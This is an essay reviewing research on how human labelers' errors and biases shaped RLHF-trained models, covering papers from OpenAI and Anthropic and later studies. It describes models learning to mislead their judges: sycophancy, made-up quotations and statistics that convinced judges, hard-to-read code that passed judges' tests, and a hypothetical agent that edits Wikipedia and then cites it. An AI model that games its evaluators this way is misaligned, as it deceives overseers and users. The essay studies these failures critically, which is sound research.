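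The vote doesn't prove that those four labelers overlooked the error. In a separate exercise, labelers rated summaries from 1 to 7 on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The instructions for that exercise limited a summary to 5 for accuracy if it contained any statement, however small, that was not in the post. The instructions for comparisons had no such limit. A labeler could therefore have noticed the error, given the summary a low mark for accuracy if asked, and still preferred it because the alternative left out most of the post.

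Across models, a summary's coverage score correlated strongly with its overall score, which suggests that labelers cared a great deal about coverage. The policies trained on labelers' choices beat the models trained only on human-written summaries on all four qualities, especially coverage. Labelers also rated their summaries as more accurate, so rewarding coverage did not obviously make the summaries less faithful.

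The final 6.7B policy still made some misstatements after training. The paper prints a second comparison, which the researchers chose at random, between two of the policy's summaries. In the original post, a dog owner says that local fleas have become resistant to the usual treatments and that a drug called Comfortis is "the only thing that has worked so far". The first summary says that fleas are developing resistance to most products, "including Comfortis", which is the opposite of what the owner wrote. The second says that Comfortis is not a long-term solution, although the owner had used it for about a year and was worried about its side effects.

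The researchers did not comment on these errors or report the labelers' choice, so the example shows only that the trained policy still misstated its source. Comparisons like this one are also limited because they let a labeler record that one summary is better than another, but not that both are wrong.

Summary length also affected labelers' choices. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted those choices from the sources of the two summaries and the ratio of their lengths, then used it to estimate what labelers would have chosen if the lengths had been equal. The preference for their best policy over the human-written reference summaries fell by about five points, to around 65%, so length explained only part of the preference.

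Labelers' liking for length also showed in the experiment with edited summaries. People who did not know which version was which preferred the improved one 88.6% of the time when it was longer than the original and 76.2% when it was shorter.

If the two kinds of edit were equally good, and length helped one as much as it hurt the other, the pull of length can be worked out from the log-odds:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\log\frac{0.886}{0.114} - \log\frac{0.762}{0.238}\right) \approx 0.44$$

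By a rough estimate, people would then choose the longer of two equally good versions about 61% of the time. The preference for length may be weaker than that, because adding a missing fact may improve a summary more than cutting a redundant phrase does, in which case people were partly rewarding better edits. A policy could still gain by adding details, and each added detail increases the chance of an error, though this doesn't show that labelers preferred false statements.

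In the November 2022 post that introduced ChatGPT, a chat assistant trained by similar methods, OpenAI wrote that the model sometimes gave plausible-sounding but incorrect answers. It said this was hard to fix partly because reinforcement learning had no source of truth. It also attributed the model's wordiness partly to its trainers, who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. OpenAI gave no data for either statement, but it directly admitted a bias in its trainers, which suggests that the people who judged summaries in 2020 were not the only labelers who preferred length.

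### False content that fooled the reward model

Some errors in the papers look like labelers' mistakes but were made by the reward model. Bai and colleagues found three cases in which their reward model was confidently wrong on the comparisons from Anthropic's earlier project. In all three, it scored a thorough, sophisticated but misleading reply higher than a better one that admitted ignorance.

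In the worst example, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant says it doesn't know and suggests using Google. In the other, it claims to have searched Google and says that there are 270 electors and that a candidate needs at least 250 of them. There are actually 538 electors, and a candidate needs 270. The reward model scored the false explanation much higher.

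No labeler chose that reply during training, because Anthropic's researchers had written both replies for the earlier test. According to them, the reward model had learned only from text written by models and badly misjudged something unfamiliar. Labelers may have contributed indirectly. If they usually preferred a full answer to "I don't know", the reward model would have learned to do the same, and that preference is right whenever the full answer is true. We can't tell from this example which explanation is correct.

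A clearer case from the summarization project suggests how a sound preference can turn into a bad rule. Stiennon and colleagues added the question "What should I do?" to human-written reference summaries of posts from a Reddit forum where people tell embarrassing stories about themselves. People on that forum are not asking for advice, so the addition misrepresents the post. The smaller reward model preferred the altered summary about 66% of the time.

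The small reward model seems to have learned that asking for advice is good in itself, probably because around two-thirds of the training posts were about relationships and many of the people who wrote them did want advice. Labelers who favored summaries that included the request were following their instructions, which asked whether a summary served the same purpose as the post. The larger reward model mostly avoided the mistake, preferring the unaltered summary 74.5% of the time.

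Even the larger model made mistakes on individual facts. In one post, a user tried to show a friend a picture of a tarantula, and the friend smashed the phone. A labeler improved the summary by changing "I lost a good friend" to "I lost a good phone". The reward model scored the improved version 0.64 lower, which corresponds to a predicted 35% chance that a labeler would prefer it. When another labeler changed "I don't like her" to "I still like her" in a summary about a crush, the score rose by 0.64.

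### Errors that labelers caught

The reward model did much better with larger errors. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, the larger reward model chose the original about 97% of the time. It was trained on labelers' choices, so labelers probably favored summaries that got such basic facts right, although what the model had already learned about language may explain part of the result.

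The best evidence that labelers noticed unsupported statements comes from the news summaries. Labelers gave the first three sentences of an article an average of 6.23 out of 7 for overall quality, and the human-written reference summary 5.54. Stiennon and colleagues checked a sample of 143 judgments to make sure this was not an error.

The three sentences scored higher partly because they were about 50% longer than the reference summaries. The researchers estimated that the sentences would have scored 5.68 at the same length, still slightly higher than the reference summaries.

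The rest came largely from 20 judgments in which labelers rated the copied sentences at least three points higher than the reference summaries. They favored the reference summary by a similar margin in only seven. Leaving out the 20 cases would have raised the reference summaries' relative score by about half a point, which is most of the gap. Most of the reference summaries in those cases left out a key point or added information that was not in the article, and at least three did both.

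Both faults probably arose because the dataset used as summaries the "highlights" that news sites print beside an article. Editors often write highlights for readers who have already seen the headline, but the dataset left the headlines out, so a highlight could skip the main point or mention a fact that wasn't in the text. The researchers concluded that the labelers' judgments were reasonable and that treating the highlights as reference summaries was potentially a mistake.

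As the researchers had hoped, the labelers compared each summary with its source and marked down statements that the source did not support, even though a person had written them. The added information may well have been true, since it came from the news site itself. But to the labelers it was "totally confabulated", and they were right to mark it down because their task was to judge whether a summary matched the article.

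The researchers looked into these judgments because the result surprised them. If labelers had wrongly favored a summary that the researchers also expected to be better, the scores would have looked normal, and the researchers would have had no reason to check.

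## What the limitations and discussion sections said, and what they left out

Researchers who recheck labels only when a result surprises them will mostly find the kinds of error they can already imagine. The best record of what each team imagined is its paper's discussion of limitations. The table lists the sections that raise any of five concerns about human judgment. "Not raised" means the concern is absent from the main text, though it may appear in an appendix.

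| Concern | Stiennon and colleagues | Nakano and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues | Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels are costly or noisy | 5, under limitations | 5.2 | 5.2, 5.3 | 2.1 |
| Whose preferences should count | 5, under broader impacts | 6.4, as a question about standards of truth | 5.2, 5.3 | 7.2 |
| Labelers already misjudge some outputs | Not raised | 4.1, 6.1 | 3.6 and a footnote to 4.3, in passing | 2.1, 6.1 |
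| Future outputs will be too hard to judge | 1 and 5, under future directions and broader impacts | 6.4 | 5.1, through an earlier project on books | 7.1 |
| Models may learn to exploit their judges | Not raised, except as deliberate misuse in 5 | 6.4, 6.5 | Not raised; 4.3, on hedging, comes closest | 6.1, in general terms |

All four teams discussed cost or noise, whose preferences count, and the prospect of outputs that people cannot judge. They differed most on whether labelers were already failing. The WebGPT and Anthropic teams said they were, at least sometimes, but neither gave the point much prominence. The WebGPT paper has no limitations section, and its remark about subtle hallucinations is in a sentence explaining why the team had not tested something. The Anthropic researchers made their strongest statement in a commentary on sample replies, and their limitations section only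 refers back to it. The limitations passages in the OpenAI papers describe labels as expensive and labelers as unrepresentative, but don't mention that labelers sometimes accept false statements.

### Cost, disagreement and whose preferences count

The limitations paragraph by Stiennon and colleagues is about time and money. Reinforcement learning for their 6.7B model took about 320 GPU-days. Collecting the comparisons was so expensive that they could not gather an equal amount of high-quality human-written summaries for a model to imitate. They therefore could not test whether judging summaries was a better use of the labelers' time than writing them.

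Ouyang and colleagues reported that training the largest InstructGPT model by reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, or 1.6% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3's original training. They concluded that spending more on alignment was a better investment than building a larger model.

The InstructGPT limitations section acknowledges that having one person judge most comparisons could hide disagreements between labelers, and so cases in which a single model would not suit them all. It suggests that if a text mainly affects a minority group, labelers from that group should perhaps have more say than the average labeler. This makes sense for an offensive joke, but when two labelers disagree about the year of a treaty, at least one of them is wrong, and the remedy is to look it up. The section covers labelers' beliefs, cultures and personal histories but not their mistakes, and it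 treats the 27% of cases in which they disagree mainly as differences of preference.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" was unusually frank about whose preferences shaped the model. It said the model had been aligned to the preferences of the labelers, the researchers, and the customers whose prompts were used. A customer might want a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want. Most customers had come off a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees, which tilted the group toward the company's own networks.

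Stiennon and colleagues thought that researchers' labels were probably the wrong "gold standard" for tasks more contentious than summarization, and that developers should hire people from the affected groups as labelers. Bai and colleagues suggested that an independent organization with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could build a public dataset of preferences, since private companies with a financial interest were making these decisions out of public view. Nakano and colleagues did not expect everyone to agree with their rules for trusting sources, and they called for research across disciplines to find practical and sound criteria for evaluating factual accuracy.

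These proposals would change who judges or who writes the rules, but a more representative group of labelers can still share a popular misconception.

### Errors now and errors later

Stiennon and colleagues described mistakes by summarization models as "fairly low-risk and easy to spot", but expected the mistakes of more powerful systems to be subtler and more dangerous. Under future directions, they listed tasks that people cannot easily evaluate and proposed training models to help people judge them.

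The contrast between summaries and harder tasks is fair, but "easy to spot" means only that a careful reader could spot the problem. The researchers did not measure how often their labelers did, and their final policy's summaries still sometimes reversed the meaning of a post.

In the discussion section of WebGPT, Nakano and colleagues worried that citations made the model's answers look more authoritative to users, who might rely on them too much because of automation bias, the well-documented tendency to defer to automated systems. The labelers saw the same citations and could have had the same bias. WebGPT does not make that connection there, although it later warns that models might cherry-pick references to convince labelers.

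The WebGPT paper also describes a more elaborate way to fool a judge, and this is the most concrete account in the four papers of how a model could exploit its labelers. A model that could fill in web forms might edit a Wikipedia article and then cite it. A labeler checking the answer would find a matching passage on a site that most people trust. Even if no human demonstrator had done this, reinforcement learning would probably make the behavior more frequent once the model tried it. The researchers considered the risk from WebGPT very low, since it could only send searches to Bing and follow existing links, but they wanted stronger proof of safety before anyone gave more capable models access to the web.

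Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their work on improving current systems did not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman ones. As an example of a task that people find hard to evaluate, they cited OpenAI's earlier work on summarizing books. Some of their own prompts were also hard to judge. Open questions, which come without a source text, made up 12.4% of the prompts in their comparison data, but the discussion does not cover how well labelers could check the answers.

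### Anthropic's example of a subtle error

Bai and colleagues came closest to stating the general problem. They hired professional writers to compose ideal exchanges between a person and an assistant, then asked labelers to compare the writers' replies with their models' replies. Labelers preferred the main model's replies 56% of the time. The researchers advised caution about this result because many of the writers' questions were "softballs" that a model could easily answer well.

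One question was about the origin of "gaol", an old spelling of "jail". The writer traced it to medieval Latin "gabiola" and Old French "gayole". The model gave "gaolium" and "gaolie" instead, in an equally confident tone. The researchers said that the model's answer contained subtle mistakes that most readers would probably miss without a reference work. They wrote in bold that "once model errors become sufficiently subtle, they will no longer be penalized appropriately". The model's incentives might then stop matching what its developers want. They gave this as one reason not to rely on human feedback to teach honesty, or anything else for which human judgment is not the best source of information.

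The paper does not report which answer about "gaol" labelers preferred, so the example illustrates an argument rather than measuring labelers' preferences. The argument is still convincing, because an error that labelers do not notice cannot lower an answer's score, and a learned-looking word like "gaolium" may even raise it.

The researchers had one relevant measurement, which showed that their reward models were worse at predicting the labeler's choice when both replies had high scores. They offered three possible explanations: good replies are harder to tell apart, the data contained fewer of them, and two high-scoring replies tend to have similar scores. Only the first concerns the difficulty of judging, and the researchers could not separate its effect from the others.

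Earlier in the paper, the researchers said they chose conversation because they wanted a task that was as familiar as possible. They expected human feedback to be most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to draw out but hard to write down as rules. But labelers who are used to conversation may not know the subject being discussed. Without knowing any Latin, they could judge whether a reply about the word "gaol" was polite and clear, but not necessarily whether it was correct.

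The limitations section adds two concerns. The researchers believed they were "just scratching the surface" of honesty, and they had studied their models' average behavior, not their worst-case behavior. Comparisons are poorly suited to finding rare failures. Suppose one reply in a thousand contains a dangerous falsehood and labelers catch every one. Fixing them all would raise the model's win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, far too little to notice in a test of a few thousand comparisons.

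### Books that labelers had not read

Before the WebGPT and InstructGPT papers appeared, OpenAI had tried training on a task that labelers could not judge directly. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarize whole novels. Six of the seven authors had worked on the Reddit summaries. The team estimated that each judgment of a summary would cost more than 50 times as much if labelers had to read the book first.

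They therefore split the task into steps. A program cuts the book into short sections, and the model summarizes each one. The program then joins these summaries in groups, typically of 10 to 13, and the model summarizes each group. This continues until one summary covers the book, which takes a few rounds for a book of several hundred thousand words. At each stage, the model also sees summaries of earlier parts of the book. Labelers compared two outputs for a single step, so they had to read only a short section of the book or a group of summaries.

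The labelers could work quickly without having read the books. About 5% of the model's summaries matched the quality of human-written ones. More often, they left out important details or missed the broader context. A version of the model trained only on human examples summarized Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*, and its best attempt introduces a woman called Laura who has aggressive breast cancer without explaining who she is or how she is connected to Obama.

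This method makes each judgment easier but gives the labeler less information. Someone comparing two summaries of a group of chapters works from the model's own chapter summaries. If one of those omits a murder, neither option will mention it, and the labeler has no way to notice. Wu and colleagues pointed out that a person can trace a suspicious fact back through the layers to the original text. That works for a false detail that looks out of place, but less well for an omission, because the labeler would have no reason to check.

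The researchers also called it an open question how many real tasks people can usefully break into simpler ones. A task can be hard to judge because it takes a long time or because it requires expertise. Dividing a book into parts helps with the time, but dividing a short claim about medieval Latin would not help someone who does not know the language.

### OpenAI's own "fundamental limitation"

In OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (August 2022), Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu wrote that RLHF has a "fundamental limitation", because it assumes that people can accurately evaluate what AI systems are doing. "Today humans are pretty good at this", they wrote, but they expected the assumption to fail as models took on harder work, such as finding every flaw in a large codebase or a scientific paper. Models might then learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear instead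 of the truth.

That last warning does not appear in the InstructGPT paper, which all three had helped to write five months earlier. The reassurance is also hard to reconcile with the WebGPT paper, which Schulman and Wu co-wrote and which reported that labelers struggled to spot subtle hallucinations. Both statements could be true if most tasks were easy and a few were not. According to the post, most tasks that OpenAI's customers brought to its models were indeed not very hard for people to supervise. But it gives no figures, and customers' impressions are weak evidence because customers won't complain about false statements they don't notice.

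OpenAI's solution was to train models that help people evaluate other models. The post describes the book summarizer and WebGPT as early examples, along with a model whose written criticisms helped people find more flaws in summaries. It also acknowledges the danger that an assistant's subtle biases could spread to everything it helps evaluate. A labeler who judges from a model's chapter summaries or chosen quotations depends on that model for the evidence.

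### Anthropic replaces some of its labelers

Anthropic went further in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022), training an assistant without any human labels for harmlessness. The team wrote 16 principles, such as choosing the reply that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The assistant first criticized and rewrote its own harmful replies according to these principles, and the team trained a model on the rewritten versions. A language model then read pairs of replies with a randomly picked principle and chose the less harmful reply in each pair. The team trained the reward model on these choices instead of the labelers' choices.

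The team wanted to prepare for systems that people cannot fully supervise, make the rules easier to inspect, and avoid collecting new labels whenever the rules changed. It also wanted to correct a fault in its previous assistant, which often answered sensitive questions with stock phrases like "I can't answer that". The team traced this fault to its labelers, who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests.

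Those labelers had probably done what the researchers asked. The researchers had told them only to compare replies by how harmful they were, and a refusal to answer harms nobody. In the new tests, the team told labelers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one if both were equally harmless. Labelers then found the new assistant more harmless than the old one. Part of that advantage must come from the change in instructions, because the old assistant had learned from people applying a different standard.

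*Constitutional AI* replaced only some human labels with a language model's. The model supplied 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, but people still supplied 135,296 helpfulness comparisons. If a labeler liked a reply with a made-up web address, that preference would have gone into the helpfulness data. People also did most of the testing, including more than 18,000 comparisons of different versions of the models. Anthropic therefore still depended on labelers to catch factual errors in both training and evaluation.

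Using a model in place of human judges also had weaknesses. The assistant's criticisms of its own replies were often inaccurate or overstated. After too much training, the new model added lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to its answers, even in response to a racist question. Bai and colleagues warned that needing less human feedback would also make it easier to release systems that people had not thoroughly tested and observed.

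### A basic limit or the next problem?

One critical paper, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), treats human error as a basic limit of the method. Defenders of the earlier papers argue that the teams deliberately chose tasks people could judge and named the harder cases as the next problem. The clearest version of that defense is OpenAI's August 2022 post, which is not an independent assessment because three InstructGPT authors wrote it.

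The defenders are right that the teams foresaw outputs too hard to judge. Every paper mentions them, and OpenAI had published its work on books before WebGPT or InstructGPT. The choice of tasks supports the defenders for Reddit summaries, where the labeler had the whole source on the screen. It supports them much less for InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant, whose users could ask about anything. The biggest difficulty for the defense is that two of the four teams reported already having the problem. Subtle hallucinations and mistakes about "gaol" came up in ordinary questions and answers in 2021 and 2022, not in predictions about superhuman systems.

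Critics can also cite OpenAI, a defender of the method, which called the reliance on accurate human evaluation a "fundamental limitation" a year before Casper and colleagues used similar words in their title. The phrase could mean that training on human judgments cannot correct an error that nearly all the judges make. That follows from how the reward model works, and nothing in the four papers contradicts it. The phrase could also mean that such errors are common enough to undermine the method in practice. The papers do not establish that, and some of their results are evidence against it for the tasks they studied. For instance, training on Anthropic's labels improved its large models' scores on TruthfulQA, even though the labelers did little fact-checking.

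Better procedures can also extend what labelers can judge, as providing references and splitting up books did. But labelers then judged whether a quotation supported a claim, or whether one summary matched others, and could miss errors in the material they no longer saw.

Much of the dispute is therefore about how often labelers failed on ordinary tasks, and neither "pretty good" nor "challenging" gives a rate. Researchers could test this by having labelers check outputs whose errors are already known. Labelers should catch nearly all the errors in everyday outputs if the defenders are right, and start to fail only on long or specialized ones. The critics' view implies that labelers would miss many errors in everyday outputs too, and more after a model has trained on their approval.

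## Later experiments on whether human judges notice errors

Three months after it published the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI tested whether labelers notice errors (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*). It paid some labelers to write summaries that each contained a deliberate, well-hidden flaw. Other labelers looked for problems in the summaries and found the planted flaw only 27% of the time.

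### Planted flaws

Like the people who judged Reddit summaries, these labelers could read the source text. But the texts (stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages) were roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long, and each summary covered one aspect, such as a story's setting. The researchers set no time limit. They told labelers to take long enough to cover every possible criticism in at least nine cases out of ten, but to read only as much of the text as they needed.

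Labelers who also saw eight criticisms written by a model found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those who did not. Each rate has a standard error of five points, so the 18-point gap is about two and a half times its standard error and unlikely to be chance. The help made little difference to the quality of the criticisms. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of criticisms valid when labelers had help and 73% when they did not.

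Finding a flaw is a different task from choosing the better of two outputs, so these are not error rates for comparisons. A rough conversion is possible, though. Suppose a labeler compares an honest summary with a misleading one that looks equally good. The labeler chooses the honest summary on noticing the flaw, which happens with probability d, and otherwise guesses. The chance of a correct choice is

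$$d + \frac{1-d}{2}$$

This gives 64% for unaided labelers and about 72% for those with help. If the misleading summary reads better than the honest one, both figures are too high.

Stiennon and colleagues had called the mistakes of summarization models easy to spot, which was too optimistic for longer texts, at least when someone had tried to hide the mistake. The 27% is probably too low for the Reddit project, where the posts were shorter and nobody had hidden mistakes. In the model's ordinary summaries, labelers found something to criticize 54% of the time without help and 78% of the time with it. Most of the extra criticisms were minor or concerned omissions, although labelers with help also found more inaccuracies.

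Two years later, OpenAI tried the same idea on code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, hired contractors from the pool that labeled data for ChatGPT. Some of them added subtle bugs to code that ChatGPT had written. They tested each bug on a code-reviewing model and were supposed to keep only those it missed at least once in three attempts. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, then reviewed the code. They could run it and look things up, and took a median of about 50 minutes.

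The human reviewers still caught far fewer of the bugs than ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a model that the team had trained to criticize answers. The test should have favored people, since it left out bugs that a model always caught. The researchers thought people did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews. People also lacked knowledge of particular Python libraries, and some of the bugs were very hard to find. WebGPT's labelers had spent about 10 minutes on each comparison. These results suggest that more time and relevant experience would not necessarily have solved their problem with subtle hallucinations.

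### Answers that a labeler had called flawless

Planted bugs may differ from the mistakes models make on their own, so McAleese and colleagues ran their critic on a large set of ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, another contractor reviewed the answer with the criticism, and in 24% of these cases decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without seeing a criticism, only 6% received similarly low ratings.

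This experiment comes closest to measuring missed errors in real training data. The four papers' agreement rates compare the judgments of unaided labelers, and a second unaided labeler would have found few of these errors. But the 24% applies only to answers that the critic had flagged, and the 6% may come from a broader sample, which would exaggerate the difference. Some contractors may also have accepted false criticisms, because the critics invented problems much more often than people did.

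The project also produced some evidence that labelers judge more consistently when they have something definite to check, an idea that Nakano and colleagues had not tested. Contractors often disagreed about which of two criticisms of a program was better, but they agreed much more when the researchers gave them a description of a known bug in the program. The programs in the two conditions came from different sources, so the description may not account for all of the improvement.

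In another test, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs was correct, without running either. One program had passed a full set of tests and the other had failed. The contractors' accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder and was poor on the hard ones. Criticisms from an early version of the critic made no significant difference. Of the OpenAI experiments discussed here, this is the only one that measures how accurately people choose between two outputs, which is what the four papers relied on.

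This paper concludes that typical people can no longer consistently evaluate the output of language models without help. One of its authors, Jan Leike, had co-written OpenAI's August 2022 statement that people were "pretty good" at evaluating AI systems.

### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether human judges share a bias toward confident language. They had five models summarize news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. They used hidden instructions to tell the models to sound authoritative or cautious, and gave no such instruction in the default condition. They then asked crowdworkers to mark the errors in each output, checking facts with Google or Wikipedia. The researchers carefully checked a sample of about 300 outputs themselves.

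| Style of the output | Factual errors: crowdworkers | Factual errors: researchers | Misstated the prompt: crowdworkers | Misstated the prompt: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

If every error that crowdworkers marked was real, they caught 57% of the factual errors in cautious outputs, 21% in default ones and 9% in authoritative ones. Individuals probably noticed more, because the team combined several people's marks by majority, so an error that only one person found did not count. The researchers' own rates are also uncertain, because they checked only about 60 outputs in each style, and each rate for factual errors is based on 15 errors or fewer. The trend is probably too large to be due to chance, but the exact percentages could easily differ in a larger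 sample.

In an earlier part of the study, crowdworkers' agreement on factual errors was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hosking and colleagues considered this level of agreement good, but in the later part crowdworkers missed most of the factual errors in default outputs.

In Hosking and colleagues' data, a change in tone alone cut the share of misstatements of the prompt that crowdworkers caught by more than half, from 33% in the default style to 13% in the authoritative one. InstructGPT's labelers counted the same kind of error on closed-domain tasks. If they had caught InstructGPT's inventions only half as often as GPT-3's, its advantage over GPT-3 on those tasks would disappear. InstructGPT tended to hedge, so its tone probably did not hide errors this way, and OpenAI had trained its labelers more closely. Still, a difference in style can distort such a count more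 than one might expect.

Judges may also notice an error but give it little weight. A separate group of crowdworkers rated overall quality from 1 to 5 by their own standards. Refusing a reasonable request lowered an output's rating the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the prompt lowered it only a little. This makes it more plausible that Anthropic's labelers helped train its reward model to score a false account of US elections above an admission of ignorance.

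Assertiveness and quality ratings were strongly correlated (0.68), although better answers may sound more assertive. People also gave the cautious outputs the lowest ratings. Instructions can apparently reverse a preference for confidence, but this may produce a different fault, such as InstructGPT's hedging.

### Replies that agree with the user

A false statement can also please a judge who already believes it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) studied sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, then had crowdworkers choose between a reply that corrected the user and one that agreed. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without looking anything up.

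The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize as false. To make the test difficult, the researchers prompted a model to deceive people subtly and used a reward model to pick the most convincing of 4,096 attempts. Some of the hardest "misconceptions" are debatable, such as the statement that learning music helps boost your thinking, and the researchers acknowledged that a few might be true. The result is therefore better evidence that persuasive writing can mislead non-experts than it is of how often ordinary replies do.

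The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, or at least the researchers did not select people who did. Anthropic's labelers, by contrast, judged replies in conversations they had written themselves, so a reply that agreed with "the user" agreed with the labeler judging it.

Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 of these comparisons from the helpfulness data that Bai and colleagues had released. GPT-4 labeled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that predicted the labeler's choice:

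$$p(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

Here φᵢ is +1 if reply A has more of feature i, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if neither does, and αᵢ is the weight of that feature. The model predicted 71.3% of choices in new data, about as many as Anthropic's largest reward model did.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the features that best predicted labelers' choices. Its effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to win, so a reward model trained on such labels could favor either truth or agreement when the two conflict. However, GPT-4 judged which features the replies had, so any mistakes it made about which reply was more truthful carry over into the results.

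The reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2, trained partly on these comparisons, showed the same mixed pattern. It scored a sycophantic reply above a bare correction such as "I don't think that's right" 95% of the time, but this is an unfair test because a bare correction explains nothing. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than sycophantic replies, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

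None of this proves that labelers caused the sycophancy of finished assistants. Claude 2 already showed some sycophancy before reinforcement learning began. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 openly available models from five families at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to continue text rarely abandoned an answer when the user objected, while every model with further training did so at least sometimes. This suggests that later training contributes to sycophancy, but that training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences.

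Research on sycophancy has also focused on the models. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field and criticized it for not evaluating how people perceive the models' replies. Without asking labelers, it is hard to say how much flattery they would notice or mind.

### Judging the same tasks before and after RLHF

If labelers miss certain errors, training on their approval might produce more of those errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on two tasks with known right answers. One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice, and the other was to write a program. People judged each model's outputs from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which version they were judging.

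The 35 judges for the reading task came from Upwork, and most were teachers, writers, editors or students. They had three minutes for each question. The 10 judges for the programming task were university students with Python experience. They had 10 minutes and could run the code on their own test cases. Judges earned more for correct decisions.

The researchers trained the reading model once with a reward model for that task and once with a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. They had found that their judges usually wrote only two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests.

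| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs that judges approved, before and after | All judgments that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but judges approved their outputs more often. In the first reading experiment, judges ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They tried at least as hard on the trained models' outputs, using the full three minutes in both cases and writing slightly more tests for the trained model's programs.

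The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up quotations full of economic figures, and the judge replied that the "statement and statistics" showed the answer was right. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow. One of its programs passed every test the judge thought of but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

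The reading judges worked under much harsher conditions than the labelers in the four papers. They had three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or around 3,700 words, which most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read. High error rates are therefore unsurprising. The increase in error rates after training is more important, because the time limit was the same before and after.

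### Was the training realistic?

That increase has drawn serious criticism. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found two problems that the original paper does not mention. During training, the reading model received only the first few hundred words of each passage, which in 86–88% of cases contained too little information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passage. So the model could rarely learn to answer correctly, and its reward depended on how good its argument sounded.

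Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used the general reward model, this time with full passages, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had not improved in the original experiment. They did not repeat the study with human judges.

They attributed the original result entirely to the missing text, but their follow-up does not quite support this. When they removed the text again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so some other change must have contributed. The criticism is also weaker for programming, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. Chandna and colleagues said they would be somewhat surprised if the shortened descriptions explained most of the effect.

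*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They said that popular training software often cuts text short, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source.

The critics have the stronger argument about what normally happens in training, because a developer would usually give the model the text it has to answer questions about. But the measurement of human judges is still valid. The judges did have the whole passage, and they approved many more wrong answers after the model had been rewarded for arguments that only had to sound right.

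How far this applies to the four papers depends on what input their reward models received. The reward models for Reddit summaries and WebGPT were given the post or the quoted passages, so they could learn to penalize misstatements. For open questions, the reward models for InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant had only the prompt and the reply, much like Wen and colleagues' reward models. But InstructGPT had learned many facts from its original training text, so it could often give a true answer, while the reading model seldom could.

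Errors can also get harder to find when models are not trained on human approval. Saunders and colleagues trained their models on examples rather than with reinforcement learning. Labelers found nothing to criticize in fewer than 15% of the weakest model's summaries but in more than 30% of the best model's. Many of the best model's summaries were no doubt better, but even among summaries that labelers knew to be flawed, models were less able to write a useful criticism of the stronger models' work.

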